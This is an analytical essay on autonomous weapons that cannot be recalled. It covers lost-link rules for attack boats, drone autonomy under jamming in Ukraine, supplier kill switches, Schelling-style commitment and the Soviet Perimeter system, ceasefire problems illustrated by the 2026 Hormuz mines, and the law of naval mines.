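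Frankel's discussion of cruise missiles is more useful for the boats. These missiles fly for hours and steer themselves, so a coded message could make one disarm its warhead, turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, climb to where radar could see it, and switch on a beacon. A boat could similarly leave the area on an agreed course and broadcast its position. A would keep the boat, and B could observe it leaving rather than rely only on A's word. For ballistic missiles, Frankel considered disarming the warhead the cheapest method but insufficient on its own, because the threatened country would still see a missile coming.

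### How jamming encouraged autonomy in Ukraine

Constant jamming in the war in Ukraine has tested the choice between stopping and carrying on when a drone loses its link to the operator. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, calls electronic warfare one of the main drivers of autonomous systems. The link often fails during the final approach, and if the drone stopped then, the jamming would have saved the target.

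Last-mile autonomy, now routine on both sides, lets a drone finish its attack despite enemy interference. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called this "task-level autonomy", meaning the software handles jobs such as tracking and final guidance, but the drone is not a fully independent weapon.

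The best-known figures on the benefits of autonomous navigation come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, she wrote that it raised the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the claim that March. Ukraine would need nearly seven drones for each successful strike at a rate of 15 per cent, but only one or two at 75 per cent.

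Those numbers are best read as rough estimates. Bondar also described the improvement as three- or fourfold, but a rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold. She cautioned that the strikes were not very precise when Ukrainian forces wanted to hit a specific point rather than just land near it. Autonomous navigation also makes up for operators' lack of skill, so jamming explains only part of the gap. Even if the true gain were only twofold, a commander would find it hard to choose a drone that aborts its mission when its link fails.

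Armed forces can also avoid radio jamming by controlling a drone through a long fibre-optic cable that it unreels in flight. The cable carries the operator's commands and the camera's pictures, so jamming cannot affect them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reported that the share of the National Guard's drones using such cables had risen from about a fifth to 70 per cent. The operator can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if the target is the wrong one. Jamming therefore does not always push armed forces towards removing human control.

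Cables restrict how far a drone can go, and they can snag or break. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reported that countermeasures were already in development and treated AI targeting as the next phase of the contest. Cables would also be awkward for A's fleet, since 100 boats manoeuvring around each other for weeks could hardly each trail one. A cable might suit a short attack by a few boats, or a missile fired from a boat at a ship.

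Armed forces have responded differently to the jamming of satellite navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russian long-range drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This doesn't help an operator recall the drone. But a weapon that can locate itself without satellites can also stay within a set area while it is being jammed, so the same equipment could make a stray weapon less dangerous.

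The effect of jamming changes quickly. Militarnyi's *Researchers: Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reported that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026, which researchers attributed to improvements in satellite guidance. A lost-link rule that made sense against one year's jammers may be too cautious or too permissive against the next year's. A can update the boats in harbour but may be unable to update those already out of contact.

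Ukraine offers strong evidence that jamming creates pressure for autonomy, but weaker evidence about recall. A small attack drone has only a few minutes of battery left when its link fails, so it cannot carry on for long whatever its software does, whereas A's boats can stay at sea for weeks. One expert consulted by UNN warned that even on a 200-kilometre flight, an error along the way could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He did not expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term.

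The Ukrainian practice suggests a narrower rule for the boats, under which a jammed boat could finish an attack that a person had already ordered but could not choose a new target. If 25 of the 40 jammed boats had assigned targets, those 25 would keep going until they had finished their attacks. The other 15 would stop at once, so B could still remove them by jamming. After a ceasefire, though, A could give B a list of the targets that its stray boats might still attack, and B could move those ships away.

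### Switches held by suppliers

So far A has controlled its own radios and software, but many armed forces rent satellite links and buy software from private companies. A company that can withdraw its service may be able to stop a weapon, or prevent its owner from stopping it. If A's boats receive their renewals through a commercial satellite network, an interruption would idle them after 30 minutes. If the boats are instead designed to carry on when they lose contact, the same interruption would leave A unable to recall them. The company's executives might not know which rule A had chosen.

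Ukraine faced this kind of dependence in 2022, when it planned to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with explosive sea drones. The drones relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so Elon Musk, the private citizen who runs SpaceX, could block a state's attack. He refused a request to activate Starlink around Sevastopol, and said in 2023 that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected this to say that it had never been on there.

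In 2026 the Pentagon sought permission to use Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic sued, government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during military operations. Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch and no access that would let it do so.

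A contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier a way to prevent it. Anthropic claimed the right to set conditions but denied that it could shut down a model the military was already running. SpaceX could cut off its service, because its satellites have to carry every message. For A, the practical test is whether the boats need something from the company every day. Software stored on a boat will run without its maker's help, but a satellite link works only as long as the supplier provides it.

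A government that has seen either dispute has a reason to bring the satellites and the software under its own control. That would protect A's fleet from a company's change of mind, but it would also remove an outsider who might have refused to help restart the boats during a truce. B could not have relied on that refusal anyway, because a supplier based in A's country would be under A's laws and its executives might take A's side.

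## Why might a state want a weapon it cannot recall?

A government that cannot stop its weapons cannot back down at the last moment, and some strategists have argued that this makes its threats more believable. Most governments, though, would treat a boat that ignores a stop order as defective.

Suppose state A holds an island that is worth 2 points to state B. A warns that if B lands troops there, A's boats will attack B's shipping for ten days, and B will lose 1 point a day. But once B has landed, attacking would widen the war, and A might prefer to give up the island. If B sees only a 10 per cent chance that A will attack, it expects to lose 1 point and gain 2, so it lands. If the boats would attack automatically and A could not call them off, B might put the chance at 90 per cent. It would then expect to lose 9 points and gain 2, so it would do better not to land. The threat works whenever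 B puts the chance above 20 per cent.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) takes a standard illustration from Schelling, the game of Chicken played with cars. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees him do it and can still steer, and if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

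Schelling also described a milder method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A climber roped to a companion cannot credibly threaten to jump off the mountain, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and his companion may give in before that happens.

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn took automatic threats to their extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a computer, linked to sensors across the United States, that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. An enemy would have every reason to fear this "doomsday machine", but Kahn rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people too automatically. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* made the idea famous with a Soviet machine that nobody could switch off.

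### Straub's proposal

In *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, the computer scientist Jeremy Straub (2016) considered a less destructive version, in which states or other groups deter or threaten opponents with unmanned vehicles and weaponised software that their owner cannot recall. He compared these weapons with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

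The comparison holds in one respect. If A's boats need no orders, B cannot escape punishment by killing A's leaders or cutting their communications. But 100 boats cannot destroy B, so B might decide that the island is worth the losses. A nuclear power also keeps control of its missiles until it launches them, whereas A would give up control of its boats before B had done anything.

Straub's other comparison was with the Japanese soldiers who fought on after their country surrendered in 1945. The best known, Hiroo Onoda, stayed in the Philippine jungle until 1974. He believed that leaflets announcing the end of the war were an enemy trick, and gave up only when his former commander travelled there and ordered him to. An enemy who expects such resistance cannot assume that defeating a government will end the fighting.

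Leys pointed out that these soldiers were nearly harmless, unlike boats that sink ships, so Japan could still assure the United States that peace would hold. Onoda also eventually obeyed an order, but a boat without a receiver cannot be given one.

### A tripwire on the Korean border

Leys described a case in which a government might be tempted by a weapon it cannot recall. In it, members of the US Congress want to bring American soldiers home from the border between North and South Korea and replace them with robotic sentries. South Korea welcomes the robots but wants the soldiers to stay. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but if North Korea killed them, an American president could hardly avoid going to war. Schelling had made this argument about small American garrisons abroad. Robots cannot die, so a president could accept their loss without going to war, and South Korea might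 respond by building nuclear or autonomous weapons of its own.

As one remedy, Leys considered placing autonomous weapons near the border in advance and programming them to strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed. Because South Korea would still worry that Washington might call off the strike, the weapons would cut all contact with American commanders when an attack was triggered. Leys saw an obvious danger that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set them off and start a war nobody wanted.

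Cutting contact at that moment only partly solves the problem of making the promise to South Korea credible. American commanders could still disable the weapons the day before, when North Korean troops were massing and the pressure to avoid war was greatest. Giving up control earlier would make the promise more credible, but commanders would lose the chance to correct a fault before it triggered the weapons.

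### What was automatic in Perimeter?

The usual historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it. Accounts differ on how much of the process was automatic.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson's 2009 description of Perimeter. Once officials turned it on, the system monitored sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found any, it checked whether communication links to the General Staff, the military's central command, still worked. If they did, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person, who might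 be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, then decided whether to launch.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, describes a smaller role for the machine. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If warned of an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible without ordering one. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still choose not to retaliate, for instance if a single explosion looked like an accident.

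The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after the post had confirmed the explosions and established that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Podvig describes Perimeter itself as one of the communication systems for sending the order, using missiles that transmitted it directly to the silos. In *The Dead Hand*, Smith (2009) recounts a 1984 test in which a missile rose from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded the launch, but it attracted little attention.

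In both accounts, a person makes the final decision. They differ on whether a computer or the staff of the reserve post checked the conditions, and Podvig says that no outsider knows how freely that staff could act. People also disagree about whether the system entered service. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich helped perfect it. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that some former Soviet officials said the Dead Hand never became operational. These claims may refer to different things, since the transmitting missiles could have gone on duty without a fully automatic mode.

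A Soviet document from 1985, quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), supports that reading. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that his colleagues had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the leaders would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He wanted something very like Kahn's machine, which suggests that the Soviet Union did not yet have one. Podvig concluded that the idea never won enough support and that the Soviet command system never operated that way.

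Later writing often describes the version of Perimeter that Belyakov wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents the system as an automatic and largely irrevocable commitment. A RAND paper lists the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main ways an unintended nuclear war could start. If Podvig is right, a government considered an automatic threat and kept people in charge instead, so Perimeter is poor evidence that states will choose weapons they cannot stop.

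### Would the enemy believe it?

An automatic threat deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson as saying that Soviet officials were secretive by habit and feared that the Americans would disable the system if they knew of it. A would have a similar difficulty with its boats. B needs enough detail to believe the threat, but the same detail could help B defeat it. For example, if B learns that the boats attack when 1,000 troops land, it can land 900.

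Giving up control is also harder to prove with software than with a steering wheel. The other driver can see the wheel on the road, but B cannot see whether A's boats have a hidden override. A has a strong reason to keep one, to stop the boats if they attack by mistake. Horowitz and Scharre, in the CNAS report, therefore doubted that other governments would believe a leader who said an autonomous system would start a war and he could not stop it.

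Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to such a threat when they have good reason to believe it. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading troops with missiles or aircraft. President Putin decides whether to launch in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects the attack. In the first survey, 800 members of the British public thought nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely in the automatic version. In that version, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent in the other. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a clear effect on people's willingness to defy it.

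The pattern was different among 117 British members of parliament. They saw no meaningful difference in the chance of nuclear use, putting it at 38.5 per cent if Putin decided and 39.1 per cent if the launch was automatic. But their support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower in the automatic version. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

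The experiments are weaker evidence on whether a real enemy would believe the threat. Every participant who read about the automatic system also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. B would have no such assurance about A's boats. The results also may not carry over to conventional weapons, because an incoming nuclear weapon is far more frightening than ten days of attacks on shipping.

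A leader can also lose control without gaining any deterrent effect. The CNAS report observed that sending autonomous systems into a crisis commits leaders to actions chosen in advance, even if they would rather not take them when the time comes. Those actions cannot deter B if B doesn't know what they are.

### A threat that B cannot end by complying

A false trigger does more damage when nobody can correct it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a sensor fault or a misread exercise triggers A's boats. The chance of at least one false trigger over 20 years is then about 18 per cent. If A could recall the boats in time nine times out of ten, the chance of a mistaken attack over the same period would fall to about 2 per cent. An outsider might also trigger the boats deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the danger that a hostile group could hack an automated nuclear system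 to start a war between its enemies.

The threat can also backfire after a genuine trigger. Suppose B lands on the island, A's boats begin their ten days of attacks, and after two days B considers withdrawing. If A can recall the boats, B loses 2 points by leaving. If B stays, it loses 10 points to the attacks but keeps an island worth 2, a net loss of 8, so it should leave. If A cannot recall the boats, B loses 10 points by leaving but only 8 by staying, so it should keep the island.

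A weapon that nobody can recall can thus discourage B from landing, but it gives B no reason to leave once it has landed. Because A has trouble binding itself, which is the commitment problem, B has reason to doubt both A's threat and the assurance that Schelling thought must go with it, that B will be spared if it complies. Removing the recall button makes the threat easier to believe, but it also makes the assurance impossible to keep.

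A time limit could ease this conflict. If the boats stop by themselves after three days and B thinks the chance of attack is 90 per cent, B expects to lose 2.7 points, which is still more than the island is worth. A could also tell B when the attacks would end. But if B came to think the chance was only 60 per cent, its expected loss would fall to 1.8 points and it would land. B would still have no reason to leave early, because the boats would fight for the full three days whatever it did.

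### Assured retaliation and uncertain warnings

Defenders of automatic retaliation can argue that it makes leaders less likely to start a war by mistake. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether a warning of incoming missiles is real before he launches his own.

Two of Thompson's sources, including Yarynich, told him that the Soviet Union had built Perimeter to deter itself, by restraining leaders who might launch too early in a crisis, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, which quotes Thompson's article. This would help explain the secrecy, because the Americans did not need to know about a system meant to calm Soviet leaders.

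The effect could be large. Suppose a leader rates the harm of launching on a false alarm at 100 points and the harm of failing to answer a real attack at 50. He should launch only if he thinks the warning is more than 67 per cent likely to be real. If a protected system gives a 90 per cent chance of retaliation without him, the expected harm of waiting during a real attack falls from 50 points to 5, and his threshold rises to about 95 per cent. The CNAS report therefore acknowledged that banning automatic retaliation, as pledges of human control over nuclear use would do, might give a country that feared losing its leaders more reason to strike first or to act on a false alarm.

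But the leader's patience depends on retaliation being likely, which does not require a machine that nobody can stop. In Podvig's account, the Soviet Union relied on hardened silos, several ways of sending orders, and staffed reserve command posts. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The leaders could therefore wait for actual explosions before ordering a launch.

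Assured retaliation does not remove the temptation to act early, either. Podvig notes that since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against it as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons. He thinks the wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain, and that the basic Soviet procedures have probably survived.

A's equivalent would be a reserve of boats in a defended harbour, with a crew ashore who could send them out if headquarters fell silent. B could not escape retaliation by destroying A's headquarters, and A's officers could wait to check a doubtful sonar contact. The crew could also keep the boats in harbour if they found that a broken cable had caused the silence.

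## What happens at a ceasefire when weapons cannot be recalled?

In Leys's scenario, an American submersible sinks a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire between two governments that already distrust each other's account of how the war began. An American autonomous aircraft had classified the radar of a Chinese autonomous air-defence system as hostile and fired first. The clash destroyed both machines and the logs that might have explained their behaviour, and each side accused the other of provoking the war. After the cruiser sinks, American officials admit for the first time that they cannot reach their submersibles, and the talks collapse.

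The Americans had reasons to keep quiet before the sinking. China would have learned from a warning that stealthy weapons were hunting its ships and that its attacks on American satellites had worked. But silence made the sinking look more like treachery. Suppose China was 80 per cent sure that the United States meant to keep the truce, and put the chance of an attack at sea at 10 per cent if the Americans were sincere and 50 per cent if they were not. After the sinking, its confidence should fall to 44 per cent. Had the Americans warned that five submersibles were out of contact, China might have put those chances at 70 and 90 per cent, and its confidence would have fallen only to 76 per cent.

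China might suspect that the Americans had invented the stray submersibles as cover for a planned attack. A precise warning would be harder to abuse, because a government that had admitted to five strays could not excuse an attack by a sixth. But the warning must also be accurate. In the scenario, the submersibles had orders to patrol the South China Sea, but the cruiser sank in the Strait of Malacca, where a Chinese captain who trusted a warning based on those orders might have thought he was safe.

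Even a few weapons that cannot be recalled can ruin long negotiations. If each of five submersibles has a 1 per cent chance per day of sinking a ship, the chance that at least one ship is sunk during a 30-day truce is about 78 per cent.

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre described two ways such weapons could prolong a war. The fighting might continue after both governments had agreed to stop, or the inability to stop it completely might undermine the truce talks and prevent an agreement. The second can happen without a single attack, if B refuses to sign because it knows that A cannot recall its weapons at sea.

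### New Orleans and the peace of 1815

Horowitz and Scharre added that governments had trouble stopping their forces long before those forces included machines. Their example is the Battle of New Orleans, fought on 8 January 1815 by armies that did not know British and American negotiators had signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December. About 2,000 British soldiers were killed, wounded or captured. The treaty provided for fighting to stop only when both governments had ratified it, which took until February. The War of 1812 was therefore not strictly over at the time of the battle, though Horowitz and Scharre describe it as having ended.

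The negotiators expected news to travel slowly at sea, so the treaty gave ships 12 days after ratification to stop capturing each other off most of the American coast, and up to 120 days in the most distant waters. If a ship took a prize after the deadline, its government had to return it.

The last naval action of the war came after even the longest deadline had passed. On 30 June 1815 the American sloop Peacock met the British brig Nautilus in the Sunda Strait, in present-day Indonesia. The British said the war was over, but the American captain suspected a trick and attacked. He released the brig when he learned that the British were right.

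A and B could write similar deadlines into a truce, based on how long each boat's permission to attack lasts. The other half of the arrangement, returning ships, would work less well because a navy can return a captured ship but not a sunken one. The Peacock's captain could also change his mind when he saw better evidence, whereas a boat with a dead receiver cannot receive news that the war is over.

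### The mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The nearest real test so far involves sea mines. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March a senior officer of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that controls much of Iran's activity in the strait, declared it closed and warned that ships entering it could become targets, according to Chihi, in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*

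Reports that Iran was laying mines followed within days. On 13 March, Axios' *How Iran mining the Strait of Hormuz could threaten the world* (2026) reported that American forces were attacking minelaying vessels and that the White House claimed to have destroyed 30 of them. But the American government did not confirm that there were any mines. CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships* (2026) later noted that President Trump had denied having reports of any and that the Pentagon had seen "no clear evidence" of them. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, denied that Iran was laying mines.

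In April Trump made a two-week ceasefire conditional on the "full, immediate and safe" reopening of the strait. Iran may have been unable to meet that condition quickly. According to Chihi's summary, the New York Times cited American officials who said Iran had laid the mines haphazardly, might lack accurate records of them, and could not find them all. Currents might have moved some. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the reopening would take "technical constraints" into account. That fits the American account, but he did not say Iran had lost any mines.

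The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Clearing Strait of Hormuz of mines could take 6 months* (2026) reported that a senior defence official had told members of Congress in a classified briefing on 21 April that fully clearing the strait of mines could take six months and was unlikely to start before the war ended. The official thought Iran might have laid 20 or more mines, some of them floated into place remotely using satellite navigation. A Pentagon spokesman called the information "inaccurate" but offered no other estimate. Four days before the briefing, Trump had announced that Iran, with American help, had removed or was removing all the mines.

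The ceasefire apparently did not stop Iran from laying more mines. Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) cited an American official and another source who said that the IRGC's navy had laid them that week, and the Pentagon later gave the date as 23 April. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the next day that any further minelaying would violate the ceasefire. His warning did not address the harder question of whether a mine laid before the truce would violate it by sinking a ship afterwards.

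### The June memorandum

On 18 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. Its point on mines was poorly worded. According to Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026), it mentioned "demining by the Islamic Republic of Iran" and something that would be "instated within 30 days". This could mean that within 30 days Iran had to finish clearing the mines, Iran had to start clearing them, or normal traffic had to resume.

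Iran was poorly placed to finish clearing the mines in 30 days. Chatham House noted that Iran's forces were better at laying mines than at removing them, and that others might not trust Iran to do the job alone. But Iran might know where the mines were, what types it had used and how it had set them. Chatham House wanted Iran to take part for this reason, and also because helping would show that Iran meant to keep the peace and would give it less reason to lay new mines.

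Meanwhile, estimates of the number of mines had risen to about 80. On 26 June, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, gave that figure for the usual shipping lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026).

Trump announced on 8 July, before the 30 days were up, that the ceasefire was no longer in effect, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects* (2026). The United States said its new strikes were a response to Iranian actions against commercial ships. In August the Egyptian news site El Balad relayed an Axios report in which American officials accused Iran of not keeping its promise to clear the mines. Iran had only 20 days of truce to clear them, so the episode does not show whether it could have finished, or would have tried to.

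### Eleven mines

American forces announced the start of their own mine clearance on 11 April. On 27 August, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, declared the international shipping lanes free of Iranian mines. Dayanc (2026) reported in *US CENTCOM claims shipping lanes open in Strait of Hormuz* that he credited navy divers, SEALs and aircraft from several services. Two days earlier, Trump had made a broader claim, saying that the navy had cleared all international waters in the strait, according to Schuler (2026) in *Trump Says U.S. Navy Has Cleared All Mines From Strait of Hormuz*.

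Kazianis (2026) pointed out in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* that Cooper's claim covered only the strait's two main routes, and that Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had removed. A British maritime security centre still showed a mined area on its charts.

Citing American officials, the Axios reporter Barak Ravid wrote on X, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda, that the operation had removed more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane. Only 11 were mines, and "just a few were properly deployed", as quoted in Vesti Kavkaza's *US finds just 11 mines in Hormuz*. Searchers removed about 18 suspicious objects for every real mine.

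The estimate of 80 could still be right despite that count. Ravid's figure covered the main lane, and some mines may have lain elsewhere, drifted away or sunk. But there may never have been anywhere near 80. Both numbers come from people outside Iran, which has not published its own.

The danger of new mines remained. Within days of Cooper's announcement, American forces said they had struck two launchers that were about to fire mine-carrying rockets into the strait. Stephen N R (2026), in *US cleared Hormuz mines*, noted that The New York Times could not confirm this, but that Iran had shown such a rocket in a 2025 exercise. The rocket carried one free-floating mine, probably too small to sink a modern tanker. In late October Cooper said the main routes were still clear, according to Gulf News' *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz*.

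Iran gave a very different account in November. On the 16th, Shafaq News' *IRGC ties six tanker incidents to "mined Hormuz"* (2026) reported that the IRGC said it had mined the southern passage in retaliation for the American blockade, and that six tankers had suffered fires, sinkings or other incidents over one weekend. Stickings and Watkins (2026) reported in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* that the IRGC went on to announce mine strikes daily, and that naval experts doubted these claims.

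On 1 December Iran claimed that two more tankers had hit mines near the Omani coast. *Iran says two oil tankers hit sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* (News, 2026) could not verify this and noted that the Critical Threats Project, an American research group, had discussed whether Iranian drones or cruise missiles might have caused such explosions. The American military said it had destroyed a sea drone two days earlier to prevent it from laying mines. The two governments had still not made a breakthrough in their talks.

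### Did the mines keep the strait closed?

Mines can close a waterway without hitting anything. The introduction to RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), an interview with the mine-warfare specialist Scott Savitz, gives the risk that even a few mines had landed in the strait as one cause of the paralysis. The Stimson Center quoted a declassified CIA report from 2009 that already described an Iranian strategy of deterring shipping with "a few mines or the threat of mining".

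A rough calculation shows why the number of mines matters so much to a shipowner. Suppose a tanker 50 metres wide sails down a lane 3.7 kilometres wide, and a mine explodes if the ship passes within 3 metres of it. If the mines lie at random across the lane, each has about a 1.5 per cent chance of being close enough to explode. With 3 working mines in the lane, the risk per trip is between 4 and 5 per cent. With 40, half the estimated 80, it is about 46 per cent. The owner doesn't know which figure applies, and even the lower risk would be hard to justify to a crew.

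Still, traffic seems to have depended more on the state of the conflict than on the number of mines. The strait emptied after the 2 March announcement, when Iran was also threatening ships with drones and missiles. Some vessels passed through during the April truce, until Iranian forces fired on tankers and declared the strait closed again. After the June memorandum, about 25 ships a day passed through, compared with around 125 before the war, although large-scale mine clearance had not yet begun. In mid-November, more than eleven weeks after Cooper declared the lanes clear, Shafaq News described the strait as largely closed.

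In June, the mines kept ships out of the central channel even during a truce. Ships used two narrow routes instead, one along Iran's coast and one along Oman's. Chatham House thought that traffic could not return to normal until the central channel reopened, but that the greater obstacle might be political, because minesweepers work slowly and predictably in confined waters and cannot do so if they expect an attack.

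Iran also had reasons to want the danger to continue. The US Navy's top officer said in July that the mining was meant to push ships towards Iran's coast, where Iran could control them and charge tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). He was speaking for one side of the war, but Iran had charged some ships for passage, and it gained bargaining power because others thought only Iran could make the strait safe.

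This makes Iran's statements about the mines hard to interpret. In April, American officials said that Iran had lost track of them. In August, three days before Cooper's announcement, another Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that only Iran knew where they were. Neither statement is good evidence of what Iran's navy had in its records, because a government might say it cannot find its weapons in order to delay, or say that it can in order to make itself indispensable.

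Emma Salisbury, a fellow at the Royal Navy's strategic studies centre, had foreseen the difficulty in April. She told Fortune (2026) that if the Americans announced they had cleared the strait, Iran need only reply that they had not found everything. While the United States in Leys's scenario has a reason to hide its stray weapons, Iran had a reason to exaggerate the number of its own, and could do so easily. In either case, a rival would have trouble learning from the government's statements how many weapons were left.

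The case therefore supports only part of Leys's argument. Weapons that neither side could quickly remove made a ceasefire harder to carry out. But public evidence does not show that a leftover mine sank a ship during a truce and ended the talks, as the submersible did in his story. Fighting resumed in July amid accusations of deliberate attacks on shipping.

### Mines compared with moving weapons

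American officials identified two types of mine in the strait. The Maham 3 weighs about 300 kilograms and floats below the surface on a mooring. The Maritime Executive reported that it can detect a ship by sound from about 3 metres away. The Maham 7 weighs about 220 kilograms and rests on the seabed. Neither type moves toward a target, so a ship that stays out of the minefield is safe from both unless a mine breaks loose.

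This makes it possible to reopen a waterway in pieces. In May the US Navy directed ships to a southern route it had spent weeks clearing, while mines were still a danger on the usual one. Nobody could reopen a waterway this way with A's stray boats around, because a boat could enter a lane an hour after searchers had declared the lane empty. B's merchant ships would need an escort or have to wait in harbour until all the strays were accounted for.

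In other respects, boats are easier to deal with than mines, because they burn fuel and show up on radar, while a mine can lie hidden for months. Ten stray boats with fuel for three weeks would be a serious danger in the first days of a truce but probably no danger after a month, unless they had stopped with their sensors and missiles still working. The Pentagon's estimate of six months would be very pessimistic for them.

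Removing stray boats could be more dangerous than clearing mines. The Maham mines in the strait did not fire at the divers who came to destroy them, but a stray boat might treat an approaching patrol vessel as an attacker. A could let B sink its stray boats on sight, and tell B their last known positions and the distance at which they open fire. A would lose some boats and reveal some secrets, but B could end the danger without waiting for A to restore its radios, much as the Americans cleared mines that Iran had not.

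The free-floating mine that Iran demonstrated in 2025 falls between the two. It drifts with the wind and current, so its owner soon loses track of it, but it can't chase a ship. Lawmakers singled out this type more than a century ago.

### What the law requires of mines

The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored "automatic contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. These early rules for lost contact require mines to be designed to become harmless without a later order to stop.

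The convention also requires each state, when the war ends, to do its utmost to remove the mines it has laid and to tell the other side the location of any anchored mines off that side's coast. During the war, states that can no longer keep watch over their mines must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. Iran did some of this in 2026, when the IRGC issued warnings about mined areas and semi-official media published maps of supposedly safer routes. But by late June, Iran had not publicly confirmed the number or exact positions of its mines.

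Several gaps weaken the convention. It applies as a treaty only if every state in the war has joined it. Its wording covers contact mines, but the Maham 3 responds to sound. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a government can evade the ban by naming a military purpose as well.

The San Remo Manual, a statement of the law of war at sea published by a group of lawyers and naval experts in 1994, fills some of these gaps, though it is not a treaty. It applies to mines in general and adds that states must record where they lay them. A state cannot fulfil a duty to remove its mines if it cannot find them, as American officials said had happened to Iran.

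The most exact figures are in the rules for land mines. Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, excludes anti-ship mines. Its strictest technical standard is for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

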